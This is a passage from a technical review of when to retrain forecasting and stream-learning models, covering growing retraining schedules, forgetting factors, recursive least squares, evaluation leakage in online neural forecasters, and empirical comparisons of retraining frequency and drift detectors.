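Sima and colleagues count every retraining as one unit, whatever the amount of data. If retraining on more data takes more compute, doubling saves even more. In the example, the doubling schedule processes about 1,000 values in total, while constant retraining processes more than 500,000. *The Challenger* (2025), a study of when to switch to a model that uses a new data source, finds that a schedule with growing gaps can miss the best moment to switch by much more than one with evenly spaced retrainings.

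*Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026) describes a working system that retrains on this schedule. The system answers database queries with language models and uses a small model to calibrate their scores. It retrains the small model whenever its labelled sample has at least doubled, and delays the first training until it has enough examples of both possible answers to avoid overfitting.

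The best amount of data growth between retrainings depends on c. For the mean forecaster with σ² = 1, it is about 37% when c = 0.06, and doubling is best when c is about 0.39. If the level also drifts at q = 0.0003, the growing gaps of the 37% schedule reach 20 steps after about 55 observations. From then on, drift matters more than extra data, and the forecaster should switch to the fixed interval. If it instead retrained only when the data doubled, the model fitted after 4,096 observations would stay in use for another 4,096 steps. By the formula above, its staleness would grow to about 1.2, slightly more than the noise variance.

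### The MNIST check

Even fewer retrainings can be enough if the forecaster knows how fast the loss falls as data accumulate. Sima and colleagues give a schedule for a loss proportional to 1/t^α after t observations, where α is now an exponent below 1. The number of retrainings grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the stream's length. At α = 0.5 and 10,000 observations, the schedule has three retrainings, after about 135, 1,580 and 5,410 observations.

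In a test on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, a small neural network saw the images in random order. The network made a third to a quarter as many mistakes when updated at every step as when retrained on this schedule. The schedule had three retrainings, so this result doesn't contradict the factor of two for doubling. Part of the gap comes from the first 135 images, which an untrained network has to classify.

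The constantly updated network also used far more computation. It took one training step per image on a batch of 256, or about 2.6 million image presentations in all, while the scheduled one needed about 14,000. The ratio rose with the length of the stream, so it could exceed four on longer streams. The images came in random order, so the experiment did not test the effect of drift.

### A trigger for breaks at unknown times

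For sudden breaks, Sima and colleagues combine a growing schedule with a loss-based trigger. After each retraining, the algorithm adds up the model's mistakes and compares the total with the most that a model fitted to that much data should make if nothing has changed. If the total exceeds that limit by too much, the algorithm declares a break, discards the data from before the alarm, and restarts the schedule.

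Suppose the stream has 10,000 observations and nine breaks, which divide it into ten stable stretches. A budget of 20 retrainings then allows two per stretch. After an alarm, the algorithm waits for 10 new observations before it trains a model, retrains after 100 more, and keeps that model until the next alarm. It raises an alarm only when the model makes at least 12 more mistakes than expected, and this threshold rises with the expected number of mistakes.

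Sima and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total loss is within logarithmic factors of the guarantee for a forecaster who knows the break dates. The algorithm still needs noise-free labels, the number of breaks, the length of the stream and a constant that describes how fast the model learns. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect model makes about 50 mistakes per 1,000 predictions. The number allowed shrinks as the training data grow, so noise alone can set off the trigger. For a noisy series, the expected loss would have to include the noise variance, and an error in that variance would cause false alarms or missed breaks.

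The algorithm also covers gradual drift, in which the distribution moves by at most γ per step. Its average loss and the share of steps at which it retrains are then both of order γ^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Sima and colleagues describe γ as unknown to the learner, but their proof uses γ to choose the number of breaks that the algorithm assumes. A forecaster who follows the proof therefore needs an estimate of the drift, as with the interval formula.

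### Why no rule suits every case

Sima and colleagues also prove that, without prior knowledge, no rule based only on the current model's past losses can be close to optimal in every case. They construct two cases that allow two retrainings and have identical losses until the second retraining. In one, a new model learns quickly from fresh data, so the second retraining should come early. In the other, it learns slowly, so the second retraining should wait for more data. A rule based only on past losses must choose the same time in both cases, and in at least one of them its loss exceeds the best possible by a factor that grows as a power of the stream's length.

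The theorem applies to rules that use only losses, with no information about the class of models being retrained. A forecaster usually knows more, and can estimate how quickly the model learns before choosing a schedule. This can be done by fitting the model to 100, 200 and 400 old observations and testing each version on later ones.

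## Updating the model in small steps instead of retraining

Online learning adjusts the model's parameters slightly after every observation, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide when to retrain. This works without a trigger because a real change keeps moving the parameters in one direction, while noise moves them back and forth. Instead of setting a threshold, the forecaster chooses how far each observation moves the parameters.

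### The forgetting factor

For the mean forecaster, the update is

m_t = m_{t−1} + (1 − λ)(y_t − m_{t−1})

Here m_t is the forecast made after seeing y_t, and λ is the forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1. This is exponential smoothing with a step size of 1 − λ. If the forecast is 10.0 and the true value is 12.1, the new forecast with λ = 0.983 is 10.04, whereas refitting the five-value window gave 10.58.

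If the newest value has a weight of 1, the fading weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so people describe λ = 0.983 as a memory of about 59 observations. This is a little misleading, because the leftover noise equals that of a window about twice as long.

If the level takes random steps of variance q, the excess squared error is approximately

(1 − λ)σ²/2 + q/(2(1 − λ))

The step size therefore plays the role of the window length. A large step lets in noise and a small one lags behind the level. With σ² = 1 and q = 0.0003:

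| Forgetting factor λ | Memory 1/(1 − λ) | Leftover noise | Lag | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.002 | 0.054 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.026 | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| 0.983 | 59 | 0.0086 | 0.0089 | 0.0175 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.150 | 0.151 |

The best sliding window had an excess of 0.020. A step size twice or half the best one gives an excess of about 0.022, so a rough choice is again good enough.

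After a jump in the level, a window of 100 adjusts fully after 100 observations, while smoothing with λ = 0.983 still has 18% of the error left at that point. Smoothing corrects the first half of the error faster, in about 40 observations instead of 50. It also avoids the sudden changes in the estimate that occur when an unusual old value drops out of the window.

### Recursive least squares

The same idea works for a regression with inputs x and coefficients w. Recursive least squares keeps a matrix P, which is large while the coefficients are still uncertain, and makes three calculations for each observation:

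g = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

w ← w + g(y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − g xᵀP) / λ

The vector g sets how far the forecast error y − wᵀx moves each coefficient. With a constant as the only input, g settles at 1 − λ and the update becomes exponential smoothing. Apart from the effect of the starting values, the coefficients are exactly those that least squares would give on the whole history, with each observation's weight multiplied by λ at every step. For a linear model, these small steps are therefore equivalent to full retraining after every observation, without storing old data.

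Dividing by λ makes P grow when an input stops varying. If an input stays at zero for 500 steps with λ = 0.99, its entry in P grows about 150-fold, and the first nonzero value can then throw the coefficient far off. *Training on the Future* (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026) limits the size of P. The limit raised squared error by at most 2.8% on data sets with few series and kept errors from exploding on those with hundreds.

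Neural networks have no such exact shortcut, so online learning takes a gradient step instead. For a linear model, this is

w ← w + αx(y − wᵀx)

The same step size α applies to every coefficient. If α times the sum of the squared inputs exceeds 2, the update overshoots so far that it increases the error on that same observation. Fentazi and colleagues tried twelve gradient settings on each of ten combinations of data and model, and between three and eleven of the twelve diverged on each combination.

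### Regret

Learning theorists judge online methods by regret, the forecaster's total loss minus that of a comparison model. In static regret, the comparison model is the best single model for the whole stream. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) starts from a variant of recursive least squares without forgetting, whose static regret grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arise.

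A forecaster can have small static regret and still forecast badly. Jacobsen and Cutkosky give the example of a series that is −1 for the first half of the stream and +1 for the second. Over 1,000 observations, a forecaster that averages all past values has a total squared error of about 1,000, almost all of it after the change. The best single forecast, zero, also has a total of 1,000, so the static regret is close to zero. A forecaster that switched at the right moment would have no error, and smoothing with λ = 0.983 has a total of about 120.

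Dynamic regret compares the forecaster with a sequence of models that may change at every step. Jacobsen and Cutkosky show that for a forecaster with forgetting and a memory of M, the part of the bound that depends on change is about

M·P + dV/(2M)

where d is the number of inputs, P measures how much the comparison models change, and V is the sum of squared distances between the true values and rough guesses made beforehand. These are the lag and noise terms of exponential smoothing in another form. With the best M, dynamic regret grows no faster than √(dPT) over T observations (or d times the logarithm of T, if that is larger), and no method can guarantee a better rate. They also show how to learn the forgetting factor during the stream.

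If the best model changes less and less often, the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. If it keeps changing at a steady rate, P grows in proportion to T and the average regret settles at a constant, just as the excess of 0.0175 persists. The guarantee is loose because it must also hold for sequences designed to mislead the forecaster. For the wandering level, it allows an excess of roughly 0.2, about twelve times the excess from smoothing.

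### Running several memories at once

A forecaster who doesn't know the right λ can run several models with different memories and average their forecasts, giving each model a weight proportional to

exp(−s · total past loss)

where s sets how fast the weights react. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a well-chosen s keeps the total loss within √(T ln K / 2) of that of the best of K models. For six models and 10,000 forecasts, that is at most 95, or less than 0.01 per forecast.

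The weights can also become out of date. If a long memory's loss is 0.1 lower per forecast than a short one's for 1,000 forecasts, and the short one then does better by the same amount, the weights take another 1,000 forecasts to become equal. The method in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes one set of weights from the whole history and another from recent losses only, then combines the two according to how well each has done.

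Delayed true values make reweighting riskier. Fentazi and colleagues used six recursive least squares filters, with λ from 0.99 to 1, to correct a fixed model's forecasts 24 steps ahead. Always using the filter with the lowest past loss gave a squared error of 2.75 on transformer data and 10.52 on weather data, compared with 1.29 and 1.41 for the uncorrected model. A filter that starts to fail stays in use until its errors can be measured, up to 24 steps later. Taking the median of the six corrected forecasts and the uncorrected one needs no feedback, and gave errors of 1.17 and 0.80.

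The median can also fail, because six slightly harmful corrections outweigh one good forecast. On the transformer data, with a better-trained model and longer delays, the median did significantly worse than no correction. Fentazi and colleagues suggest that learned weights fail under delay for the same reason that picking a single winner does. But in their own tests, an error-weighted average in the style of Lee and colleagues handled the same delays better than the median did, which counts against this explanation.

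### Neural forecasters and leaked answers

*Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet, an early neural forecaster built for online updates. FSNet takes a gradient step on each new example and uses recent gradients to adjust the filters of its convolutional network. It also has a memory for recurring patterns. OneNet (2023) combines two forecasters, one that models each series over time and one that models the links between series. It updates both networks and the weights that combine them.

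Both reported large gains, but their evaluations let the models learn from true values that a live forecaster would not yet have had. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, explain the flaw with a horizon of 4. At time 11, the model learns from the true values at times 8 to 11. The evaluation then scores its forecast for times 9 to 12, even though it has already trained on the values at times 9 to 11.

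In Zhao and Shen's tests, removing the leak roughly doubled the error on average. The table gives their squared errors at a horizon of 48 steps. PatchTST is a newer neural network that they trained once on the first part of the data and did not update. ETTh2 and ETTm1 contain electricity transformer data recorded hourly and every 15 minutes, respectively.

| Data set | FSNet, leaked | FSNet, delayed | OneNet, leaked | OneNet, delayed | PatchTST, never updated |
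|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 0.85 | 4.25 | 0.61 | 4.89 | 4.10 |
| ETTm1 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 1.55 | 0.73 |
| Weather | 1.04 | 1.34 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Electricity | 5.81 | 9.44 | 2.20 | 10.85 | 4.94 |
| Traffic | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

When the online methods could update on true values before they would have been available, OneNet beat the fixed PatchTST on four of the five data sets. When they had to wait for those values, the fixed PatchTST beat both online methods on all five, and did so at horizons of 24 and 96 as well. Online updating improved the older network that FSNet builds on in 13 of 15 tests, often by a lot, but replacing that network with a better model helped more.

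Plain gradient steps on properly delayed examples also improved PatchTST in all 15 of Zhao and Shen's tests, by about 8% on average, with gains ranging from 0.5% on traffic to 27% on ETTh2. These tests used only the first 20% of each data set for training, so online learning had more room to help than it would in a system with years of history.

### Methods that allow for the delay

*Act Now* (2024) warns that online updating can make forecasts worse once the information leak is removed, because the newest example with a fully observed outcome is so old. Later methods try to use the data that has arrived since that example.

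Lau and colleagues update the model in two ways. The slow update trains on recent complete examples drawn at random from a buffer. The fast update trains a small correcting network on the newest true value, using the main network's predictions in place of values that haven't arrived yet.

Zhao and Shen's method, PROCEED, adapts the model without waiting for new outcomes. It takes one gradient step on the latest example with a known outcome, then rescales the network's parameters according to how that example differs from the current input. A second network, trained on shuffled historical data, learns which rescaling suits each difference. Zhao and Shen report errors 21.9% lower than without adaptation and 10.9% lower than with earlier online methods.

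The method in *Unmix Drift* compares the current input with past data one component at a time. Its error was lower than PROCEED's in 44 of 45 tests, by 2.7% on average. But the paper often reports higher errors for PROCEED than Zhao and Shen published, although the two papers' figures for older methods agree. Against the published errors, the method does better in only 28 of the 45 tests. Its largest gain, 12% on traffic, is measured against an error of 0.574 for PROCEED, where Zhao and Shen reported 0.511.

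Results for Lau and colleagues' method differ even more. On ETTh2 at a horizon of 24, they report that it cut PatchTST's squared error from 5.21 to 1.93. In *Unmix Drift*, the same combination raised the error from 2.88 to 9.76. *The Forecast After the Forecast* (2026) also removed the leak from several older methods and found that its own method had the lowest error on every data set. When each new method wins in the paper that introduces it, the rankings are little help in choosing between them.

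The main comparisons in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* release the true values after one step instead of after the full delay. At a horizon of 96, where the full delay is 96 steps, the method's error was 0.59 with a one-step delay and 0.89 with a 48-step delay, compared with 8.9 for the original model.

In the most careful test, Fentazi and colleagues added the delay to the released code of four methods that keep a network fixed and train small add-ons around it, then compared these methods with simple corrections. The table gives squared errors at a horizon of 24, with PatchTST as the fixed network and the shortest delay that avoids a leak.

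| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 1.52 | 1.37 | 0.66 | 4.76 | 0.41 |
| TAFAS | 1.40 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 4.81 | 0.41 |
| COSA | 1.02 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 5.52 | 0.41 |
| PETSA | 1.50 | 1.44 | 0.79 | 6.62 | 0.46 |
| DynaTTA | 0.62 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 5.46 | – |
| Median of least squares filters | 0.66 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 4.76 | 0.41 |
| Lee and colleagues' approach | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.61 | – | – |
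| Repeat the last value | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 71.84 | 2.57 |

Adaptation clearly helped only on ETTm1. Elsewhere, the largest statistically significant gain by any of the four published methods was 0.5%, on traffic, and it became a loss when the actual values arrived later. On ETTh2, repeating the last value beat the network and all four methods. DynaTTA was the only published method to beat the least squares filters significantly on any data set, and each of its updates took about 2,500 times as long as a filter update.

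The network's initial training mattered more than any adaptation. The same PatchTST design had an error of 4.76 on electricity data with one training procedure and 119.6 with another. Such differences in training may explain why tests of the same online method disagree so much.

Filters with short memories gained most from leaked answers. On ETTm1, the leak made the median of filters look 6 to 8% better, but it made a single filter with λ = 0.99 look 76% better. Longer delays also favoured longer memories when there was no leak. The best memory for a wandering level does not depend on the delay, so the drift in these data sets was probably partly temporary, and filters with short memories learned corrections just as they stopped being needed.

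### Pretrained models that read recent history

A pretrained time-series model, or foundation model, can follow a changing series while its parameters stay fixed. Its developers train it once on a large collection of series from many fields. The forecaster then gives it the recent history of a new series, called the context, and it returns a forecast. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting if the parameters are not re-estimated for the new series. The context slides forward with each observation, as the inputs do in any model refreshed without retraining.

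The review cites theory from outside time series that treats the context as evidence for updating beliefs stored in the model's parameters. In the running example, a model trained on many series whose levels wander at different speeds could judge this level's speed from the context and weight old values accordingly. Because q is hard to estimate even from 1,000 observations, most of the benefit would come from having learned in training which speeds are common. A long context also does less harm than a long training window, because the model can learn to give old values little weight.

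The context still has to fit in the model. *TiRex-2* (2026), a model designed for streaming data, finished its training with contexts of 8,192 values. Its recurrent layers can carry a summary of the past forward instead of reprocessing all of it at every step.

*CLOUDADV* (2026), which uses zero-shot models to choose the size of cloud servers, argues that they have no fitted parameters to go stale and so need no retraining trigger. This is true of parameters fitted to the user's own series, but the series can still move into a pattern that the pretraining data did not cover, so the forecaster should keep monitoring live errors.

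Tests have given mixed results on whether fine-tuning, which means further training on the user's own data, helps these models. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compared models on 30 data sets. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters, improved the median result by only 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three data sets and more than 5% worse on eleven, mostly with short series. With at most 5% of the training data, full fine-tuning sometimes failed badly, in one case raising a scaled error from 1.22 to more than 20.

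*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that fine-tuning consistently improved accuracy. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found gains overall, but they were uneven, and fine-tuning sometimes made forecasts worse. Fine-tuning is a form of retraining, so with little data it risks fitting noise, just as retraining on a short window does.

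Correcting a pretrained model's forecasts without updating the model has given more consistent gains. Lee and colleagues refit a small linear forecaster to the stream every 200 steps. They average its forecasts with the pretrained model's, using the fast and slow weights described above. They tested five pretrained models on nine data sets at horizons of 30, 96 and 336 steps, and the combination lowered the error in all 129 tests. The average gain ranged from about 4% for TTM, a model from IBM, to about 13% for Moirai, from Salesforce. On ETTh2 at the longest horizon, the gains were all under 2%.

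Each update added 0.38 seconds on two processors. Fine-tuning TTM online took about 2,500 times as long and was 5.89% less accurate on the transformer data. Lee and colleagues used the small versions of Chronos and Moirai. Larger or newer models may leave less error to correct.

Some companies may offer pretrained models only as a paid online service, which would rule out changing the parameters. *Learning the Context of Errors* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a correction for that case. A linear model predicts the pretrained model's error from the recent history and the forecast itself, so it can learn when errors occur as well as how large they are. It retrains once per horizon on complete examples, sampling newer ones more often. The correction is then weighted according to recent errors, which limits the damage if the linear model has learned noise.

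## What comparisons of retraining schedules and triggers have found

Many organisations refit their forecasting models whenever new data arrive. Spiliotis and Petropoulos tested this practice with exponential smoothing on two large collections of monthly and daily series. At each review, a forecaster can reselect the model's form (whether it includes a trend or a seasonal pattern) and re-estimate all its parameters, such as the forgetting factor, or re-estimate only some of the parameters, or change nothing. Partial updates were about as accurate as full ones, or more accurate, and needed much less computation. The findings were similar for popular machine learning methods.

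However, exponential smoothing updates its level after every observation, even if the forgetting factor never changes, so its forecasts can follow the series without a refit. The result does not carry over to a model that stays fixed between refits, like the frozen mean in the running example.

### Ten models on two sets of sales data

Zanotti studied the same question for ten global models, which each learn one set of parameters from thousands of series at once. They were linear regression, four methods that combine decision trees (random forest, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and five neural networks (MLP, LSTM, TCN, NBEATSx and NHITS). The M5 dataset has 28,298 daily series of Walmart product sales from 2011 to 2016, and the VN1 dataset has 15,053 weekly series from online sellers from 2020 to 2024. The M5 results cover only eight models because random forest and LSTM took too long to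 run on that dataset.

Zanotti compared ten retraining schedules, from weekly to never, on the last 364 days of M5 and the last 52 weeks of VN1. Each model forecast the next 28 days every day on M5 and the next 13 weeks every week on VN1. The models always received the newest sales as inputs, so only their parameters became outdated.

For point forecasts, Zanotti divides the root mean squared error by that of a naive forecast that repeats an earlier value. For probabilistic forecasts, the measure is the average loss over 14 quantiles. At the 95% quantile, for example, each unit by which sales exceed the forecast adds 19 times as much to the loss as each unit by which they fall short. The table gives both measures for M5, and the computing time saved by switching from weekly to 30-day retraining.

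| Model | Point error: weekly | 30 days | Never | Quantile loss: weekly | 30 days | Never | Time saved at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.759 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.274 | 71% |
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 | 71% |
| LightGBM | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.252 | 70% |
| CatBoost | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.272 | 72% |
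| MLP | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.277 | 31% |
| TCN | 0.849 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.272 | 0.275 | 0.284 | 25% |
| NBEATSx | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.797 | 0.262 | 0.269 | 0.276 | 36% |
| NHITS | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.279 | 38% |

For seven of the eight models, point forecasts were at least as accurate without retraining as with weekly retraining. This is partly because a global model already has a lot of data. With 28,298 series of at least two years each, the training set holds more than 20 million observations, and another week adds at most 1%.

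Without retraining, probabilistic forecasts lost accuracy faster than point forecasts, and their quantile loss rose by 2 to 5% for every model except CatBoost. Zanotti builds the range around each forecast from the model's errors on a validation set, so the ranges probably got worse because the usual size of the errors changed during the year while the best point forecast did not. If so, the forecaster could keep the model and recompute the ranges from recent errors, which would take far less computation than retraining. Zanotti did not try this.

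On VN1, less retraining often improved the point forecasts. Training once instead of weekly lowered the error by 5% for XGBoost, 6% for MLP and 15% for NBEATSx and NHITS. The training window only expands, so these models got worse with more data. Either the newest weeks were unusual or the refitted models were worse by chance, and Zanotti does not distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the VN1 models also forecast so badly that their results mean little. Linear regression had an average error more than seven times that of the naive forecast. The naive forecast is made only one week ahead, and a few odd series may dominate the average, but neither seems enough to explain a factor of seven. LSTM and TCN both scored exactly 1.960 at all ten intervals, which is unlikely for two different networks unless both produced almost the same trivial forecast, such as zero sales. Without retraining,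 probabilistic forecasts from these two networks were 12 to 13% worse and those from random forest were 9% worse, which is more than the 5 to 6% that Zanotti gives as the typical limit.

### What less retraining saves

Zanotti estimates that monthly retraining reduces computing time by about 75%. The average saving was 73% on the weekly data with retraining every four weeks, but only 50% on M5 with retraining every 30 days. The neural networks spent most of their M5 time producing forecasts, which takes as long on every schedule. MLP, for example, took 10,639 seconds when trained once and only about 7,000 seconds more when retrained weekly.

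For a retailer about the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that weekly retraining would cost an average of about $755,000 over the test year, compared with $380,000 for retraining every 30 days and $270,000 for no retraining. Zanotti accepts that a company of that size may find the difference negligible, but argues that retraining less often saves money without reducing accuracy. That is true only of the point forecasts. Retailers set their safety stock from the upper quantiles, and with 30-day retraining the quantile loss rose by 0.4 to 2.7% for seven of the eight models. At that scale, slightly worse stock levels could easily cost more than the $375,000 saved by switching from weekly to 30-day retraining.

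For each series, Zanotti also found the retraining interval with the lowest average error over all the models. For point forecasts, it was typically three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. For probabilistic forecasts, it was about two weeks on M5 and four on VN1.

These figures are less precise than they look, because the intervals perform so similarly that chance determines the best one for many series. If all ten VN1 intervals were equally good and the best one for each series were random, the median would lie between six and eight weeks, close to the reported eight to ten. The same reasoning gives 60 to 90 days on M5, so chance alone does not explain the three to four weeks reported there. Even so, choosing that interval improves results very little, as the table shows.

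We cannot learn from this study what happens when the data change a lot. Zanotti describes both data sets as stable, without significant trends or drift. If a series jumps about once in 3,300 days, as in an earlier example, only about one series in ten jumps during a test year, so the jumps have little effect on an average over 28,298 series. All the policies were fixed schedules on expanding windows, so the study also did not test triggers or different sliding-window lengths.

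### How far forecasts move between retrainings

Retraining also changes forecasts that people have already acted on. Suppose a shop's forecast of sales in the first week of December is 100 in early November, 130 a week later and 95 the week after. A buyer who follows each forecast raises an order and then cuts it. The supplier's orders then vary more than the shop's sales, and the supplier may pass on even larger swings to its own suppliers. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. After a few reversals, planners may stop trusting the forecasts.

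Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, therefore measured stability, or how little the forecast for a given date changes when it is reissued a day or a week later. The measure averages the change between successive forecasts, relative to their size. The study used the same models and sales data as before, plus daily series from the M4 competition, which cover finance, economics, industry and other fields.

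The benefit of less retraining depended on the model. On M5, going from weekly retraining to none cut the average change from 0.497 to 0.003 for TCN and from 0.120 to 0.023 for CatBoost. It fell by 22% for NBEATSx, stayed nearly the same for XGBoost and LightGBM, and rose from 0.499 to 0.552 for MLP. Zanotti concludes that less frequent retraining often improves stability, but on M5 most of the improvement came from two models.

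A stable forecast can also be inaccurate. The TCN forecasts, with an instability of 0.003, hardly responded to new sales, and TCN was the least accurate neural network on M5. Relative changes can also exaggerate instability. Many M5 products sell nothing on most days, so a revision from 0.1 to 0.2 units counts as a large change although no buyer would act on it. Zanotti's second measure avoids this problem by dividing the change between successive quantile forecasts by the typical change in the series itself. On that measure, the retraining interval made almost no difference to instability on M5. On VN1, stopping retraining roughly halved the instability of NBEATSx and NHITS but raised that of MLP by 29%.

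The average change per step also doesn't show how large each revision is. For a mean forecaster with a window of 100 and a constant level, refitting every 25 observations instead of every observation cuts the average change per step to a fifth. But each revision is five times as large on average, because 25 values enter the window at once and 25 leave it. A buyer who orders once a month may prefer fewer, larger revisions, while a warehouse that adjusts its staffing daily may not.

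For comparison, Zanotti ran exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which fit each series separately. On M4, the error of exponential smoothing rose from 1.61 with weekly refits to 5.45 with none, while the error of linear regression trained on all the series stayed at 1.58. Zanotti attributes the difference to learning across series. A simpler explanation is that the smoothing forecasts were never updated with new data. Without refits, their average change was 0.000, whereas exponential smoothing with fixed parameters normally revises its forecasts after every observation. If the forecasts were not updated, the comparison is between old and updated forecasts and does not contradict Spiliotis and Petropoulos.

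Zanotti recommends retraining about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at most every eight weeks for weekly data. The stability study did not test triggers or small online updates, so it cannot show whether irregular revisions from a trigger would disturb planners more than regular ones.

### Monitoring for breaks or averaging over windows

Eklund and colleagues compared a trigger with methods that need no detection. After a monitoring alarm, their forecaster waited five observations in this comparison, then gradually shifted weight from the old model to a new one.

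The simulations repeated each setting 500 times with a model that predicts each value from the one before. Forecasting began after 100 observations, a single break came at observation 110, and the test ended at 150. The table shows the case where the level jumps from zero. Each figure is the root mean squared error divided by that of a model fitted to all the data, so values below 1 are improvements. Monitoring here shifts its weight over 20 observations.

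| Jump in level | Monitoring | Window of 20 | Window of 60 | Average over all windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Monitoring never did worse than ignoring the break in these simulations, but it gained little, partly because it shifts weight to the new model slowly. If the alarm comes ten observations after the break and the weight shifts over 60 observations, the new model has only about 40% of the weight when the test ends. At the largest jump in the table, the 60-observation shift gave a ratio of 0.95 instead of 0.91. Averaging over windows was only 1% worse when nothing changed and 10% better at a jump of 0.8.

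They then forecast 94 British and 97 American quarterly series one quarter ahead. The next table gives the mean ratio across the series. Monitoring here shifts its weight over 40 quarters, and smoothing uses a forgetting factor of 0.95.

| Series and test period | Monitoring | Window of 40 | Average over all windows | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1992–1999 | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
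| Britain, 2000–2008 | 0.972 | 0.925 | 0.903 | 0.914 |
| United States, 1975–1986 | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1.032 | 1.043 |
| United States, 1986–1997 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| United States, 1998–2008 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 0.952 | 0.984 |

In the later British period, averaging was significantly more accurate than using all the data for 22 series and significantly less accurate for one. Monitoring was better for 12 and worse for one. The median ratio for monitoring was 1.000 in every period, so in a typical series the alarm either never fired or made no difference.

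Breaks were also much more common in the British data. Tests on the complete records, which a live forecaster would not have had, found them in 33 British series and six American ones. In the United States from 1975 to 1986, every method did worse on average than using all the data, but monitoring did so by the smallest margin. Monitoring also had less severe worst cases. For British series in the 1990s, its highest ratio was 1.05, compared with 1.27 for averaging and 1.53 for the window of 40.

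Averaging three fast-reacting smoothing forecasts, with forgetting factors of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, gave a mean error 3 to 31% higher than using all the data, depending on the country and period. For one American series, the error was about 16 times as high.

The study tests one simple trigger, with delays that Eklund and colleagues chose arbitrarily. Each series has only 32 to 46 forecasts per test period, so the ratio for any one series is noisy. They left monitoring out of their simulations with repeated breaks because the method assumes a single break. The results therefore do not show how well a trigger would work on a series that keeps changing, or whether a more selective test, such as Boot and Pick's, would make better use of the alarms.

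### When needless resets raise accuracy

Research on concept drift usually ranks detectors by the accuracy of a classifier that restarts from scratch at each alarm. Albert Bifet, one of the designers of ADWIN, argues in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* that even a detector that detects no change can raise accuracy in such a test. This happens because of temporal dependence, meaning that neighbouring observations resemble each other.

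For example, suppose each label in a stream is "up" or "down", the two are equally common over time, and each label matches the previous one 85% of the time. A classifier that predicts the more common label in its whole history is right about half the time. One that predicts the more common of the last three labels is right 76% of the time, and one that restarts after every observation, and so repeats the last label, is right 85% of the time. Accuracy rises as the classifier discards more history, even though the process never changes and there is no drift to detect.

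Something similar happens on real data. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) reports that Bifet and colleagues got the highest accuracy on two standard streams, about electricity prices and forest cover, with blind detection, which ignores the data when it decides to reset. In the paper's own tests, which included the same two streams, detectors that raised more alarms usually had more accurate classifiers. The paper concludes that drift detection is beneficial on real data because both of its classifiers did better with a detector than without one, but this comparison doesn't show whether the resets helped because they were well timed or because they were frequent. The OPTWIN experiments described earlier have the same problem, since the detector with by far the most alarms on the electricity data had the highest accuracy on these two streams.

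The remedy is to compare against a no-change baseline, which predicts that the last true value will repeat. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) showed that such a classifier beat many of the leading methods on real streams with temporal dependence. If the baseline is right 85% of the time and a classifier 88%, the classifier makes only a fifth fewer mistakes. Žliobaitė, Read and colleagues also warn that accuracy can be a misleading measure of change detectors on such data.

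Bifet and colleagues also suggest giving the classifier recent labels as inputs, and recent values help a forecasting model in the same way. For a series with a constant level, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between neighbouring values, a mean fitted to a long history has an expected squared error of 1.0. Resetting the mean to the last value at every observation lowers the error to 0.6. A model that uses the last value as an input, with the right coefficient, lowers it to 0.51 without any retraining. A forecaster who compared only the two means would choose constant retraining and miss the more accurate model.

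A trigger needs to be compared with a blind schedule that retrains equally often. If the blind schedule does as well, the trigger's timing added nothing. For data with a weekly pattern, the baseline forecast should repeat the value from the same day a week earlier. For forecasts several steps ahead, it can use only values that had arrived by the time of the forecast.

### When even correct alarms do not help

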